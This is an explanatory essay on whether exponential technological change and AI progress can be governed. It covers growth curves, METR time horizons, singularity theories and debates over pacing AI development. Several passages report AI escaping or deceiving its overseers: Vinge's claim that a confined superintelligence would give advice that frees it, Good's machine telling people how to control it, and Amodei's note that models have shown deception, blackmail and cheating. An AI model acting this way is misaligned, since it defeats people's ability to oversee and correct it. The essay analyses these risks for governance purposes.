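# Whether exponential technological change can be governed

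## What an exponential trend is and what governing one could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which technological change is too fast or too deep for people to foresee or control. Those who expect one mostly argue from exponential trends. Computers have become more powerful by a roughly constant factor every few years, and AI systems have recently improved in a similar way but faster. They expect this to continue, and many say that nobody can stop it but governments and companies can manage it. How much sense that makes depends on the kind of growth and on what exactly governments and companies would be managing.

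### The shapes growth can take

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals. With N₀ as the starting amount, t as the time elapsed and d as the doubling time, the amount at time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Linear growth adds the same amount each period. Thirty steps of one get you to 30, while thirty doublings get you to about a billion. Business Insider quotes this comparison from Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist named most often in this debate.

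A short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and people who extend that line badly underestimate later growth. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised, Kurzweil gave the example of the Human Genome Project, which was scheduled to take fifteen years. At year ten, the sceptics thought events were proving them right, but the project finished on schedule. A job whose completed share doubles every year and reaches 100% in year fifteen is only about 3% complete in year ten.

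Nothing physical doubles forever. Growth that starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then flattens traces an S-curve. The standard version, the logistic curve, with a ceiling of K, is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

While N is far below K, this formula gives almost the same numbers as the exponential one. Here are three kinds of growth from a starting value of 1:

| Doubling times elapsed | Linear (add 1 each time) | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
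|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 16 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five doubling times, the S-curve is about 3% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in slightly noisy data. After ten, it is 50% below. Because the difference appears late, a ceiling is hard to see in advance.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. Those intervals add up to two years, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times and becomes infinite by the end of them. This is hyperbolic growth. Mathematicians call the date on which the formula breaks down a singularity, and the technological singularity gets its name from this, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains.

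An ordinary exponential has a finite value in every year. It also has no "knee", because any stretch of the curve looks like any other of the same length once you rescale the vertical axis. A singularity therefore requires either faster-than-exponential growth or an exponential trend crossing a threshold that matters to people, such as machines overtaking human intelligence.

### Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns

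The most familiar exponential trend is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years, which still means ten doublings in two decades, or about a thousandfold increase. Despite its name, Moore's law is an observation about an industry, and it doesn't guarantee that the trend will last.

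Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns makes a far broader claim, that the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil attributes this to feedback, in which people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, so each stage goes faster than the one before. *What's Your Law?* (Kurzweil, 2004) applies this idea to biological evolution as well as to technology. On this view, Moore's law is just one way to get exponential growth in computing. If a new method takes off whenever an old one flattens, their successive S-curves can together approximate an exponential.

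Kurzweil put numbers on it. In Edge's *The Singularity* the rate of progress doubles every decade, and the twenty-first century therefore brings 20,000 years of progress at the rate prevailing near its start. One can reconstruct the figure. Run the first decade at twice the starting rate, the second at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, and the total is 20,460 years. Half of that falls in the final decade. (Count each decade at the rate it opens with instead of the rate it closes with, and the total also halves.)

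The arithmetic is fine, but the unit is a problem, because components on a chip can be counted while it is unclear what a year of progress is. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a similar objection about AI in *General capability*. Saying that AI is "improving exponentially" requires a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of extra heat, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has one. The shape of a curve depends on the scale, so an exponential quantity becomes a straight line when its logarithm is plotted. Moore's law survives this objection because it is only a claim about a count, but it is much less clear that the law of accelerating returns does.

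### Three meanings of "singularity"

Advocates use the word "singularity" in at least three ways, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished in his 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described change so rapid and profound that it breaks with all earlier history, but reached by steady acceleration along the same curve people have always been on. He can offer dates because the curve is continuous. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives two of them: 2029 for an AI able to do everything a human can, and 2045 for a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines.

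Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw the singularity as a limit to prediction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that our models of the future stop working once minds greater than ours exist. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster. Because this kind of singularity depends on what observers can predict, it does not require any particular growth curve.

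The third meaning is the oldest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a superior successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. It need not cause an explosion. If each generation is harder to design than the last, the extra intelligence may only keep the doubling time constant, or the doubling time may lengthen despite it.

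The three meanings have different consequences for governance. If Kurzweil is right, governments know the timetable decades ahead and have time to plan. Vinge's version implies that plans stop being useful once machines surpass us, so useful governing has to happen before then. Good's version gives regulators a specific process to watch. Kurzweil's and Vinge's versions are hard to reconcile, because if prediction fails once machines surpass us, a forecast for 2045 that starts from human-level machines in 2029 deserves little confidence.

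There is some evidence that Good's loop has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. An explosion would also require the doubling time to keep falling, and a one-off doubling of the pace halves it only once.

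### A current example: METR's time horizons

METR also tracks the best-known exponential trend in AI. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and records their times. AI systems then attempt each task six times. For each system, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success at every human task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

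A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human; when the AI succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

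In March 2025, frontier AI models could manage tasks that take a human about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can manage tasks of about a human work week, or some 40 hours. That 40-fold increase amounts to 5.3 doublings in 20 months, or one every 3.8 months.

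METR's own figure is 3.6 months. The most likely reason for the difference is that METR normally fits a trend line to the horizons of many models, while the calculation above uses only two, either of which may be far from the line. METR gives a range of 32 to 106 minutes for the first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that range alone puts the two-point estimate anywhere from 3.2 to 4.4 months. The endpoint is also imprecise, since reading "about a work week" as 30 hours instead of 40 gives a doubling time of 4.1 months.

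The choice of period and tasks matters just as much, because any doubling time for AI is measured on specific models and tasks from a specific start date. On the task set METR adopted in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, compared with about 196 days from 2019. On the previous task set, it was 165 days from 2023.

METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. METR does not fit an S-curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it doesn't show that none exists. Doubling times have been shorter since 2023, which hints at faster-than-exponential growth, although changes to the task set make the comparison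 less reliable.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by as much as 10%. This is because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 changes N₀ in the formula but not d. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date of any milestone by a little over four months.

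William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a harder problem, a statistical version of Lewis's. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in time horizons took relatively little improvement in AI. Above half an hour, difficulty rises roughly evenly with each proportional increase in task length, so the problem casts less doubt on the growth since March 2025.

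Critics worry more about which tasks are on the chart. METR also tested work that calls for judgment by asking models to design AI evaluations its own staff could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

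A constant 33-fold gap would be a weaker objection than it looks, because it equals about five doublings, or a year and a half of delay. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing, and Faisal says it has roughly tripled since June. If that holds up, messy real work has a longer doubling time as well as a later start, and forecasts based on the chart will become less accurate every year.

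On the kinds of tasks it covers, though, the trend has risen faster than simple extrapolation predicted. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March this guess already felt much too low. The work-week horizon from November, admittedly on a different set of tasks, is at the very top of the original range.

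### What there is to control

"It can't be stopped but it can be managed" runs together several things that a government or a company might try to control.

Governing an exponential trend could mean trying to control whether a technology arrives at all. This is the most demanding aim, since it fails if a single capable developer anywhere goes ahead.

Governing a trend could also mean accepting that the technology is coming and trying to control when it arrives. A one-time measure that sets developers back tenfold delays them by 3.3 doublings, which at 3.6 months each is a fixed delay of one year. A measure that doubles the doubling time causes a delay that keeps growing, so that hundredfold growth takes four years instead of two.

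A third aim is for technologies to arrive in the right order. A vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before the disease than if it arrives two years after. A government can pursue this aim by funding the technology it wants first, without stopping research on either technology or knowing when either will be finished.

Controlling how a technology is used does not change the exponential trend. Governments license drivers and set speed limits without slowing the development of cars. Controlling who benefits, through taxes, ownership, prices and access, does not change the trend either. Even if technologies arrive on time and in a good order, and everyone uses them lawfully, they can make a few people rich and leave everyone else no better off.

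Rules on how a technology is used work tolerably well as long as each misuse does limited harm, because the police can catch offenders afterwards. But if one user could do catastrophic harm, enforcement would have to be almost perfect, and controlling use would become nearly as hard as keeping the technology from existing.

Still, evidence for one aim is often not evidence about another. Even if nobody can prevent a technology, somebody may be able to delay it by five years, and a country that regulates cars well has not shown that it could have delayed them. Advocates who call a technology "managed" have given up on the first aim and are claiming success for one or more of the other four, often without saying which. Later sections test the five aims separately.

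## How advocates came to treat acceleration as a management problem

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), six years before his famous paper on the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good wrote that once the explosion began, people would hand science over to machines and no longer need to work. He said this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

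The 1965 paper also includes a condition that people who quote it usually leave out. Its best-known sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, but James Barrat points out in Gizmodo that the sentence also requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat adds that people also tend to skip the paper's opening line, where Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

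Together, the two lines imply that humanity cannot survive without the machine and that the machine must supply the instructions for its own control. This odd position leaves little room for working out how to control the machine before building it.

Vernor Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He rejected two ways of keeping it docile. If its makers locked it up, a mind thinking a million times faster than they do would eventually give them helpful-sounding advice that would set it free. If they built in rules strict enough to be safe, the machine would be less capable than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machine. He also expected laws against building such machines to fail.

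Vinge still saw room for a narrow kind of influence. He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which can have a small trigger however large it is. Because people start this one, he wrote, they can "establish initial conditions" that make some outcomes likelier than others. He went on to describe one option, amplifying human intelligence with computers, for instance through chess tournaments open to human-computer teams and networks that help groups of people work together. But he admitted that the right initial conditions might not be obvious. His definition of the singularity makes this problem worse, because if our models of the future fail beyond that point, nobody can check in advance which conditions lead to good outcomes.

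### Promise and peril

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology. He wanted to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil's reply made the word "managing" central to the debate.

Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise + Peril* that people who think about future technology often go through three stages. They begin with awe at its potential to solve old problems, then come to dread the new dangers. He hoped they would finally realise that the only responsible path is a careful course that can "realize the promise while managing the peril".

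Kurzweil's story about stages is a weaker argument than it sounds, because it makes anyone who disagrees look like someone who hasn't finished thinking. He had better arguments. He held that the benefits and dangers of technology come from the same research. In support, he quoted Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that modern medicine depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing, so you cannot keep only the good parts. Kurzweil also thought that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country, and that less responsible people would continue the abandoned research underground.

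Kurzweil and Joy agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Kurzweil accepted the dangers Joy described and said he had helped bring them to Joy's attention. Both thought technology would and should advance. They disagreed about how much of it to give up. Kurzweil would relinquish only narrow categories of technology, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. For everything else he wanted to rely on professional ethics, regulators, defences specific to each technology, and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he conceded would be hard to balance against privacy.

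Kurzweil's evidence that this could work was the computer virus. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences evolved, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers. He expected a deadlier threat to provoke a far stronger response. He is probably right, but the defenders of computer networks learned from repeated outbreaks that did limited harm. Kurzweil expected that a routine laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and defenders might not get as much practice against that.

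### From believing to acting

Kurzweil addressed everyone, but other advocates wanted a movement and already had a name for its members. Mark Potts, who also went by Mark Plus, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. By his own account, available on the Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for ownership of the word, got it, and redefined it "to involve activism".

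In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who "works to that end". He scored this effort at 25% for helping when an opportunity happened to come up, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning to create them.

Yudkowsky called the singularity a natural event, by which he meant one that happens because people go out and make it happen, as opposed to destiny, which arrives regardless of what anyone does. An activist has to believe something like this, since nobody needs to work for what is fated. But it fits badly with Vinge's view that the singularity will happen if it can. It also implies that people can decide not to bring about the singularity, a conclusion few singularitarians wanted in 2000.

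Advocates first saw it as their duty to bring the singularity about, and only later to manage it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to hasten the singularity, but within about eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. In the 2001 revision of the principles, he recalls having been sure that a superintelligent machine would be super-ethical. He still calls this "probably true", but says it is unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness to us. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

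### Two books about managing it

In 2017 Victor Callaghan, James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Armstrong edited *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, a collection of essays by scientists, philosophers and sociologists. One part of the book covers risks and responses to them, and another covers managing the journey itself. The editors wanted to lay out what society and technologists could do to make the effects of "any singularity" positive. The word "any" is deliberately cautious, because they treated the intelligence explosion as a conjecture worth preparing for. A reader who doubts Kurzweil's dates can therefore still use the book, which gives a range of options and no single programme.

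In 2022 David Wood, a futurist who has chaired London Futurists meetups since 2008, published a programme in *The Singularity Principles*, subtitled "Anticipating and managing cataclysmically disruptive technologies". By the singularity he means the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a human. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he says that AGI is possible, might arrive within a few decades, would be very hard to control, and could turn out wonderfully or terribly.

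Wood argues for early action without assuming a smooth exponential trend. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* he criticises the habit of extrapolating computer hardware trends to a date around 2045, because miniaturisation has slowed, software improves in jumps, a single breakthrough can release many others, and all this progress depends on a stable society. He thinks the uncertainty makes action more urgent, since it will probably be too late to manage superintelligent AI once it exists, and nobody can say how far off that is.

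Transpolitica's *The principles in depth* divides Wood's recommendations into four areas. One is about questioning a project's goals before it begins. Transpolitica's *Analysing goals and potential outcomes* argues that people on a prestigious project press on whatever obstacles they meet, because they feel committed to finishing it and see themselves in a winner-takes-all race. Another area covers the technology itself. Transpolitica's *Solution characteristics* includes the principle "reject opacity", which means being wary of systems whose workings people don't understand. A third is for developers. Transpolitica's *Responsible development* calls on them to maintain human oversight and objects to licence terms that let them avoid all responsibility for damage. The fourth covers how the principles should evolve and how to get anyone to apply them.

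Much of this is sensible, and some of it is more radical than it looks. Taken literally, the opacity principle counts against every current frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far), because developers understand only part of how these models work. Transpolitica also acknowledges the risk that the principles are "wishful thinking" unless people apply them, and enforcement is what writers of principles can control least.

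Wood has since changed his priorities. In August 2025 he wrote on his blog, dw2 (2025), that the main task was now to pause the development of any new type of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, until the world had good reason to be highly confident that the result would be beneficial. Previously, he had seen the main task as working out how to govern AGI as it comes into existence. He put the chance of a pause at around two in three, though one commenter put it at 1%.

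### AI companies take up the idea

Unlike most of these writers, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a frontier technology of his own to manage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed his January 2026 essay, in which he wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

Amodei gave his fullest diagnosis in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. Four years earlier, AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and now they wrote most of the software at the big AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. Amodei feared that even the government action he welcomed was at least a year behind.

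METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can manage, double every 3.6 months, so they grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three. If the trend holds, a law that takes three years to pass will apply to systems very different from the ones its drafters had in mind.

Amodei blamed uncertainty about the risks as well as slow governments. He argued that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or might escape human control, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects become known only after it has become hard to change. Anthropic had run into it with its own voluntary safety rules. He warned that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the compliance work can easily go to things that hardly matter, while large risks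 are missing from the list.

Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. It hoped the evidence would lead to better-targeted rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, especially in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. He now wanted compulsory safety tests like those for aircraft.

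He also worried that regulators would be too slow to approve new medicines. A drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he expected AI to produce many more good candidates than regulators could handle. He therefore wanted governments to restrain AI sooner and to approve the drugs it helps discover sooner.

Until September, Amodei had proposed managing the risks while companies increased capability as fast as they could, but he then decided that this was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's strategy so far as a "middle way" between not building AI and building it recklessly. The company would build carefully, succeed commercially, and make other companies compete on safety. But AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, so he now called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the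 growth of AI capability without stopping it. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies soon added their support.

This was a significant change because safety tests mostly control which systems people can use and how, while pacing is meant to control when a capability arrives. Pacing also commits companies to holding back the capabilities they compete on.

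### What the argument assumes

From Good to Amodei, these writers mostly argue that the technology will keep improving and that stopping it is impossible or would be a mistake. They think the outcome depends on what people do, and conclude that people should manage the technology.

The first assumption matters less than one might expect. Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on it, and Amodei cites more than a decade of evidence that AI improves predictably with computing power. But Vinge set out conditions under which hardware would level off and no singularity would come, and Wood distrusts the extrapolations altogether. Someone who thinks AGI has only a one-in-three chance of arriving this century still has a reason to prepare for it.

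The second claim matters more, and it combines the claim that a ban would fail with the claim that it would be a mistake. Vinge thought a ban would fail, while Good thought humanity needed the machine. Kurzweil and Amodei made both claims. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Whether a ban would fail is a question about enforcement, on which there is some historical evidence, but whether it would be a mistake depends on how large the danger is.

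The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the risk from AI is large enough to justify stopping. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He took Amodei's September proposal to mean slowing to about 50 km/h, which he argues is no use if you don't know where the edge is. The metaphor omits Amodei's reason for slowing down, which is to give safety researchers more time to learn where the dangers are. The two mainly disagree about whether researchers can do that fast enough.

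In November, Amodei defended the third assumption, that outcomes depend on choices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. The criticism is fair, because good choices can improve the odds a great deal and still leave them unacceptable.

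The second assumption is also in tension with the third. If competition is too fierce for anyone to stop, it should also put careful developers at a disadvantage, which is why Vinge expected safe machines to lose out to unrestricted ones. The best reply is that a ban on a technology fails if one capable developer ignores it, while caution by the leading developers does some good even if the others don't follow. But this works only while the cautious developers stay in the lead.

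### Who should do the managing

These writers disagree most about who should do the managing. Good had the machines' designers in mind. Kurzweil relied on professions, regulators and the police, Yudkowsky on a volunteer movement, and Amodei on companies and governments that keep each other in check.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, does not want the executives to set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and calls his September proposals "potentially good ideas". But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic, partly because the government would make its rivals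 do the testing that Anthropic already does. He expects Amodei to revise the proposals if they get in the company's way.

Anthropic has since gone public. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's November essay, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This suggests that investors did not expect the plan to cost the company much, though it doesn't make the plan insincere. However, Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a modest but real sacrifice.

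In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, Wood argues that the owners of near-AGI systems need not be bad people to put their own security ahead of everyone else's needs, because the incentives push them that way. He thinks everyone else will lose their leverage over the owners once AGI arrives.

Karpf also says nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. In his view, technology follows money, and regulation changes where the money is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. That is a good reason to think governments can influence how companies use AI and who benefits. It is weaker evidence that they can keep powerful AI from arriving, since money is currently driving a handful of companies to build it as fast as possible. When Amodei wrote "inevitable", he meant the arrival of enormous power, while Karpf is mostly talking about what companies will do with it.

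Karpf's best argument is about embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei had proposed them in September as a way to verify that companies keep their promises, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that pay would undermine the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply for one of those jobs, and evaluators paid the full rate by Anthropic's own backers would hardly be independent. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

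Amodei had already answered some of this. In June he wrote that he doubted anyone could safely entrust AI entirely to either companies or governments, and that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have. His example was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He also rejected the view that AI merely needs "better marketing", writing that people worry because the risks are real and that he had a duty to be open about them. In September he acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, and said the company had tried to put prudence before profit.

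An executive's account of his own motives cannot settle the matter, and a trust inside Anthropic's corporate structure is a weaker check than a regulator. But Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. The June plan would let the government block the release of any model that poses unacceptable risks, including Anthropic's own. In November Amodei also included embedded evaluators among the principles he wants in legislation. That answers much of Karpf's point about the banks, although a legal requirement would not by itself stop evaluators from leaving for better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate.

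## The dangers advocates name

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He said his unease began the day he met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998. Kurzweil shared that unease, and in 2005 he was still using Joy's abbreviation for the three technologies, GNR (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics).

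### Kurzweil's three technologies

Genetic engineering is the nearest danger, because a laboratory that can modify a virus to treat a disease can also modify one to cause disease. A natural virus rarely combines spreading easily, staying hidden for weeks and killing most of the people it infects, but someone could try to design one that does all three. In 2001 Australian researchers accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Kurzweil (2003) told the US Congress in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* that engineered viruses were a more immediate danger than nanotechnology. He pointed out that scientists need a regulator's approval for a defence against a new virus, while terrorists can make the virus without approval.

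Kurzweil mostly used "nanotechnology" to mean building things molecule by molecule. He expected molecule-sized robots, or nanobots, to destroy germs inside the body and clean up pollution outside it. Such jobs would take trillions of nanobots, and the practical way to make that many is to have them copy themselves. The danger is that a nanobot could keep copying itself in the wild, using plants and animals as raw material, until it had turned them all into "grey goo". The fear of such machines predates the nanobot, and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it to a 1972 lecture by the physicist Freeman Dyson.

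Kurzweil used "robotics" to mean AI at or above the human level, especially AI capable of recursive self-improvement. Kurzweil (2006) called AI without human values the most daunting of the three challenges. He argued that nanobots could protect people from engineered viruses and AI could protect them from nanobots, but nothing would be left to protect them from an AI more intelligent than humans. His best suggestion was for our civilisation to live up to its own values, since AI would emerge from it, though he admitted that this was not foolproof.

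His argument assumes that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat, but greater intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient. A locked door can stop a burglar, and viruses kill people in their millions. These examples don't show that any barrier could hold a superintelligent machine, and Vinge thought none could.

### How self-replication works

Doing twice as much damage with bombs takes twice as many bombs. A self-replicating weapon makes its own copies, so its numbers grow exponentially and the size of the initial release hardly matters. Releasing a thousand copies instead of one puts the attacker only ten doublings ahead. If cases of a disease double every three days, one case becomes a million in 60 days, as long as there are enough people left to infect.

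Kurzweil estimated how quickly grey goo, a runaway mass of self-replicating nanobots, could consume all life on Earth. Living things contain very roughly 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, and a nanobot might need 10⁶ of them, so 10³⁹ nanobots would use up all the carbon in living things. A single nanobot would reach that number in 130 doublings, which would take about three and a half hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

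The nanobots would also have to travel, which Kurzweil thought would take weeks and give people time to react. He worried more about a stealthy version, in which nanobots first spread around the world using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms, then all start multiplying in place. They would then need only 50 more doublings, or about 90 minutes. If detectors detected the attack when a thousandth of all life was gone, about 17 minutes would remain. Defenders would therefore need their own nanobots in place beforehand, and Kurzweil pointed out that these would look just like the first stage of an attack.

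The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the nanobots doubling at full speed until almost nothing is left to eat, and real populations usually slow down well before that. The 100-second figure is also an estimate for a machine nobody has built.

Nanotechnology could be safer than biology in one respect. A living cell carries all the instructions it needs to copy itself. Designers could leave those instructions out of a nanobot and make it fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil (2006) recommended this "broadcast architecture". It would help prevent accidents, although an attacker could build nanobots without it.

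### What changed in 2024

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* has a similar list of dangers. Honigmann (2024), reviewing the book in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, lists them as nuclear war, new biochemical threats, grey goo and rogue AI. The book devotes 20 pages to its chapter on peril and 40 to the one on jobs.

Kurzweil's writing about AI changed the most. In 2000 he mostly asked whether highly intelligent robots would stay friendly. *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his new book (Kurzweil, 2024), discusses more specific problems. A drone that delivers medicine to a hospital could later deliver a bomb to it. An AI general enough to stop a nuclear attack could also be used to attack, so people would have to decide how much discretion to give it. Countries don't want to give up autonomous weapons that their enemies might keep, and an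 arms race makes everyone more likely to neglect safety. Even if a superintelligent AI explained its decisions, people couldn't fully understand most of them.

Kurzweil still calls himself "cautiously optimistic", partly because most people around him in his youth thought nuclear war was almost inevitable, and it has not happened. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because nuclear weapons require scarce materials and usually a government, and governments fear retaliation. Kurzweil pointed out in 2005 that deterrence does not work on suicidal terrorists.

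### Amodei's five dangers and Altman's two

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sorts the dangers by who or what would cause the harm. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if a new country appeared in about 2027 with 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one of ours. The country stands for AI systems running in a data centre. Because these systems are software, the computers that trained one model could run millions of copies of it, which makes AI easier to replicate than any virus or nanobot.

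The country might be hostile. If it were obedient, terrorists could use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company could use it to dominate the world. Even if nobody misused it, it could put huge numbers of people out of work or make a few people extremely rich, because it would be so good at everything. The new technology it produced could also change the world fast enough to destabilise it in ways nobody intended. This list has no separate heading for nanotechnology.

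Amodei rejects two extreme views about hostile AI. The first is that AI trained to obey people will never do anything dangerous unprompted. He answers that AI models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. The second is that training must produce AI that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei thinks this argument is neat but not a proof, because it assumes that a model pursues one goal single-mindedly, whereas real models pick up many humanlike personalities from the text they learn from.

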